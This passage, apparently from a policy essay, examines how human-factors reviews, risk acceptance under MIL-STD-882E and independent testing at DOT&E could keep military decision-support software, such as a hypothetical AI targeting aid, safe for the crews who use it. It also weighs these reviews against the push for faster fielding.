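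Two older theories explain military accidents differently. According to normal-accident theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so a small fault spreads before anyone can contain it. The false missile tracks that several Patriot radars produced together fit this theory well. According to high-reliability theory, some organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they have experienced staff, defer to expertise and learn from mistakes. Its supporters point to the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. The poor training on the McCain and the Gettysburg fits this theory.

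Ding mainly objects that people who apply these theories to military software look mostly at what happens after it is fielded. Decisions during development can create the complexity, or leave even a good crew with a display it cannot use safely. High-reliability theory also treats experienced operators' freedom to work around procedures as a source of safety, but the workaround that the McCain's captain preferred removed safeguards.

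The cases are good evidence that the mechanism exists. At Dhahran, better training in the existing procedures would not have corrected the timing error, and the fault was understandable and foreseeable. The cases are weaker evidence of how much early feedback reduces accidents. Ding chose three systems that had accidents and one that did well, and the waterfall model was so common that many systems without a famous accident must have followed it too. A stronger test would compare accident rates among similar systems built in different ways. Ding acknowledges that the Kabul tool was proven in only one operation, where a mishap would have had less serious consequences, and that continuous delivery may not suit nuclear command systems.

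His recommendation is sensible even if the size of the effect is unknown, since an early session with operators costs little. Yet in December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, largely failed to call for involving testers early and getting repeated feedback from users. These two routes account for most spending on buying weapons. The policies for software programmes covered these practices better. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

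### Finding failures before there is software to test

Engineers can look for some human failures before officers have anything to try. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for doing so. They treat the person and the machine as two decision loops, each of which observes, orients itself, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. The analysis has five steps:

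1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes.
2. Mark every point where information passes between the lanes.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards through the diagram and its effects forwards.

Using the general list, analysts ask how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same result, and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. They also ask how the machine reports uncertainty and how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Other questions cover whether the person will use the output as the machine's designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

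For the targeting aid, an analyst might start with an officer reading the ranked list. If two sites score 0.701 and 0.699, a new image that changes one score by 0.003 can reverse their order, so the list may reshuffle while she is reading it. She may give up on the ranking, or approve the top site quickly before it moves. A simple remedy is to reorder the list only when scores differ by at least 0.05, or when she asks for an update. The same diagram would show that her "reject" button changes only her own list, so the programme could find that fault at the preliminary design review instead of the critical one.

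Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air-traffic aid and report no trial, so it is unknown whether engineers find more faults with it than with ordinary hazard analysis. The tracing step has no fixed procedure, so its results will depend on the analyst's knowledge of the work. Larwood and colleagues intend the method to supplement human factors and safety engineering, which is probably its best use.

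Reviewers also need to know whether work on the human side is keeping pace with the technology. Engineers often rate technology on a nine-level scale, from basic principles at level 1 to proven use in operations at level 9. In 2021 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale of human readiness levels as a standard. On that scale, a design reaches level 4 after modelling and tests of parts of the task, level 6 after a demonstration in a realistic simulation or the real environment, and level 7 after tests with representative users in operational conditions.

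If the aid's image classifier already works in another system, it might be at technology level 8 while the officers' part of the work is only at human level 4. A programme manager who reports only the 8 will make the aid look nearly finished. Reviewers who see both levels can tell that the programme may be about to commit money to a design that no officer has used from start to finish. The human level can also fall if the crew is cut. A design that six officers have tested in operational conditions has not reached level 7 for a crew of four.

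### Changes that should reopen a review

Continuous delivery, in which developers release small changes every week or even every day, gives users frequent chances to complain and developers frequent chances to respond, which is what Ding wants. Formal reviews are still useful because they record a decision, identify who made it and provide a moment to stop. Developers could release 50 harmless-looking changes without anyone checking whether the whole system still suits its crew. It makes sense to reserve formal reviews for choices that are hard to reverse, such as who decides what and how many people do the checking, and to let developers settle the rest with users week by week.

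Some later changes undermine an earlier review's conclusions. In the example, the programme could agree on these triggers in advance:

| Change | Earlier assumption that may now be false | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Officers know where the aid tends to be wrong | The detailed design and the training |
| New data source: the aid starts to use the satellite images that officers check against | An officer's check adds independent evidence | The connections between the two decision loops |
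| New mission: the aid recommends moving vehicles as well as buildings | The target will still be there after a 15-minute check | The original requirements |
| Smaller crew: four officers instead of six | Officers have 60 hours a day for checking | Staffing and the limit on sites |
| Faster tempo: 400 sites a day instead of 200 | Each site gets 18 minutes; it would now get nine | Staffing, the limit on sites and the test results |

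The last three changes can happen without any change to the code, so a software team that reviews only its own releases could miss all of them. Someone at the headquarters must be responsible for reporting them. The aid could help by alerting the commander when there are more sites than the crew on duty can check in a day, which is 240 for six officers and 160 for four.

In a war, a commander may not be able to wait for a full review. A review lasting a few hours could replace it if it ends with a named person accepting the extra risk for a fixed period.

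### Who accepts the risk that remains

Some risk will remain after every review. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, MIL-STD-882E is the Pentagon's standard for identifying hazards, eliminating them where possible and reducing the risk from the rest. Under the standard, engineers should change the design before resorting to warnings, and rely on procedures and training last.

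The programme rates each remaining risk by severity and probability. If a hazard could kill someone, its severity is "catastrophic", and the risk is high if the programme judges the event "occasional", serious if "remote" and medium if "improbable". The rating determines who may accept the risk. A service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. They must do this before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. For high and serious risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

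An assumption about the operator can therefore determine who must accept the risk. Suppose one in 200 of the aid's recommendations is really a civilian site. The programme measures probability per recommendation and puts the boundary between "remote" and "occasional" at 1 in 1,000, the figure in the standard's sample table. If officers catch 90 per cent of the errors, a civilian site gets through once in 2,000 recommendations. That is "remote", so the risk is serious and the programme executive officer may accept it. If officers catch only 30 per cent, one gets through about every 286 recommendations. That is "occasional", so the risk is high and a more senior official must decide.

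The unit of counting also matters. At 200 recommendations a day, an error rate of one in 2,000 means one wrongly approved civilian site every ten days. The sample table is based on the whole life of an item, over which at least one such error would be almost certain. An official who sees only the word "remote" may not realise that she is accepting errors this frequent.

The acceptance should state the assumption in a form that someone can check. For example, it could state that six trained officers, with at least 15 minutes for each site and an image less than 30 days old, will reject 90 per cent of wrongly labelled sites. If the headquarters then loses two officers, the acceptance no longer applies and someone must decide again whether to accept the risk. Patriot's developers left its operators to deal with its identification errors. According to *Machine Failing*, nobody tested whether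 the operators could do so until the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. If an official had signed a statement at an early review that operators could deal with these errors, testers could have checked it sooner, and investigators could later have asked who signed it.

The standard also calls for less rigorous work on software that only informs an operator's decision than on software that acts by itself. This is reasonable if the operator exercises real judgement. If she approves nearly everything the software recommends, the software is in effect making the decision, and it has received less scrutiny than it needed.

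Programmes should also confirm who now has the authority to accept serious risks. In November 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### Independent testers and users who can object

A programme manager whose superiors judge him on cost and schedule has a reason to see a human-performance problem as minor. Independent reviewers therefore need a different superior, their own budget and direct access to test data. In-house experts are of little use if nobody has to consult them. Ding reports that the Navy's own human factors engineers had no say in the effort to modernise the navigation system that the McCain used.

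The user representative's agreement gives operators some power, but how much depends on who represents them. A staff officer who has never used the aid may sign whatever the programme presents, and a junior operator may be reluctant to contradict a general. It would be better to let operators from the trial attach a written objection, which the next official up would have to answer in writing. The programme should have no part in these operators' performance reports. Operators should not have an absolute veto, since they may object to a good system only because it is unfamiliar, but an official who overrules them should have to give reasons.

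The Pentagon's main independent check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end contractor support. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the deployment of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

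The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. Military Times reported 82 civilians on the staff. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren and Representative Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) gives a starting figure of 126, citing GAO's audit. The starting figures may differ partly because some count authorised posts and others count filled ones, but by any of them the office remains much smaller than it was.

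GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they were covering more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some programmes left it because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. If the imaginary targeting aid took the middle-tier route, it might never receive an independent review.

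GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty system had reached troops because of the cuts. Outsiders would now find such a case harder to spot. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office has withdrawn its annual reports from public view, including old ones. An official said that adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from them. This is a real concern, but the public also learned from these reports that an infantry company had performed worse with the IVAS headset than without it. Withholding only the sensitive details would keep more of that information public than withdrawing whole reports.

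### When faster fielding is worth the risk

Hegseth has stated the official case for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers waiting for a counter-drone system are in danger every day it is late. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticizes the "lagging pace of acquisitions". Dhahran is evidence for both speed and user feedback, because a correction existed but the battery did not have it.

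The army should field a system before a crew trial if the delay would probably lead to more deaths than the trial would prevent. In a hypothetical case, a three-month trial would delay a counter-drone system that would save two soldiers a month, so six soldiers would die because of the delay. If the trial had a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, it would save two lives on average, and the army should field the system now. If drone attacks were rarer and the system would save only one soldier every five months, the delay would lead to 0.6 deaths on average, and the trial should come first.

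The 20 per cent is the hardest number to estimate, because without a trial nobody knows how crews will perform. Programme managers also have a reason to guess low. A one-week trial with a few crews would reveal the worst faults and take far less time, so even an urgent programme should usually run one. The calculation for the targeting aid is also weak because the army gains from speed, while civilians near a misidentified building bear much of the risk and have no representative at the review.

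Hegseth's statement also treats acquisition risk and operational risk as separate. A programme can risk wasting money on a prototype without endangering anyone. But if it skips the crew trial, the first crew to use the system in combat bears the risk of a confusing display. Correcting the fault then means changing equipment and retraining crews during a war, possibly after the fault has killed someone.

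Skipping early work may not save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technology could help the Pentagon deliver weapons faster. For example, the Army bought IVAS headsets before it knew whether soldiers would accept them, and it did not get a usable system any sooner.

Commanders can often field part of a system early. The headquarters could first use the targeting aid only to find database records that disagree with recent images, while officers continue to choose targets themselves. A false alarm would then take up about 15 minutes of an analyst's time. The army could add the ranking function after officers had shown in trials that they could catch its mistakes.
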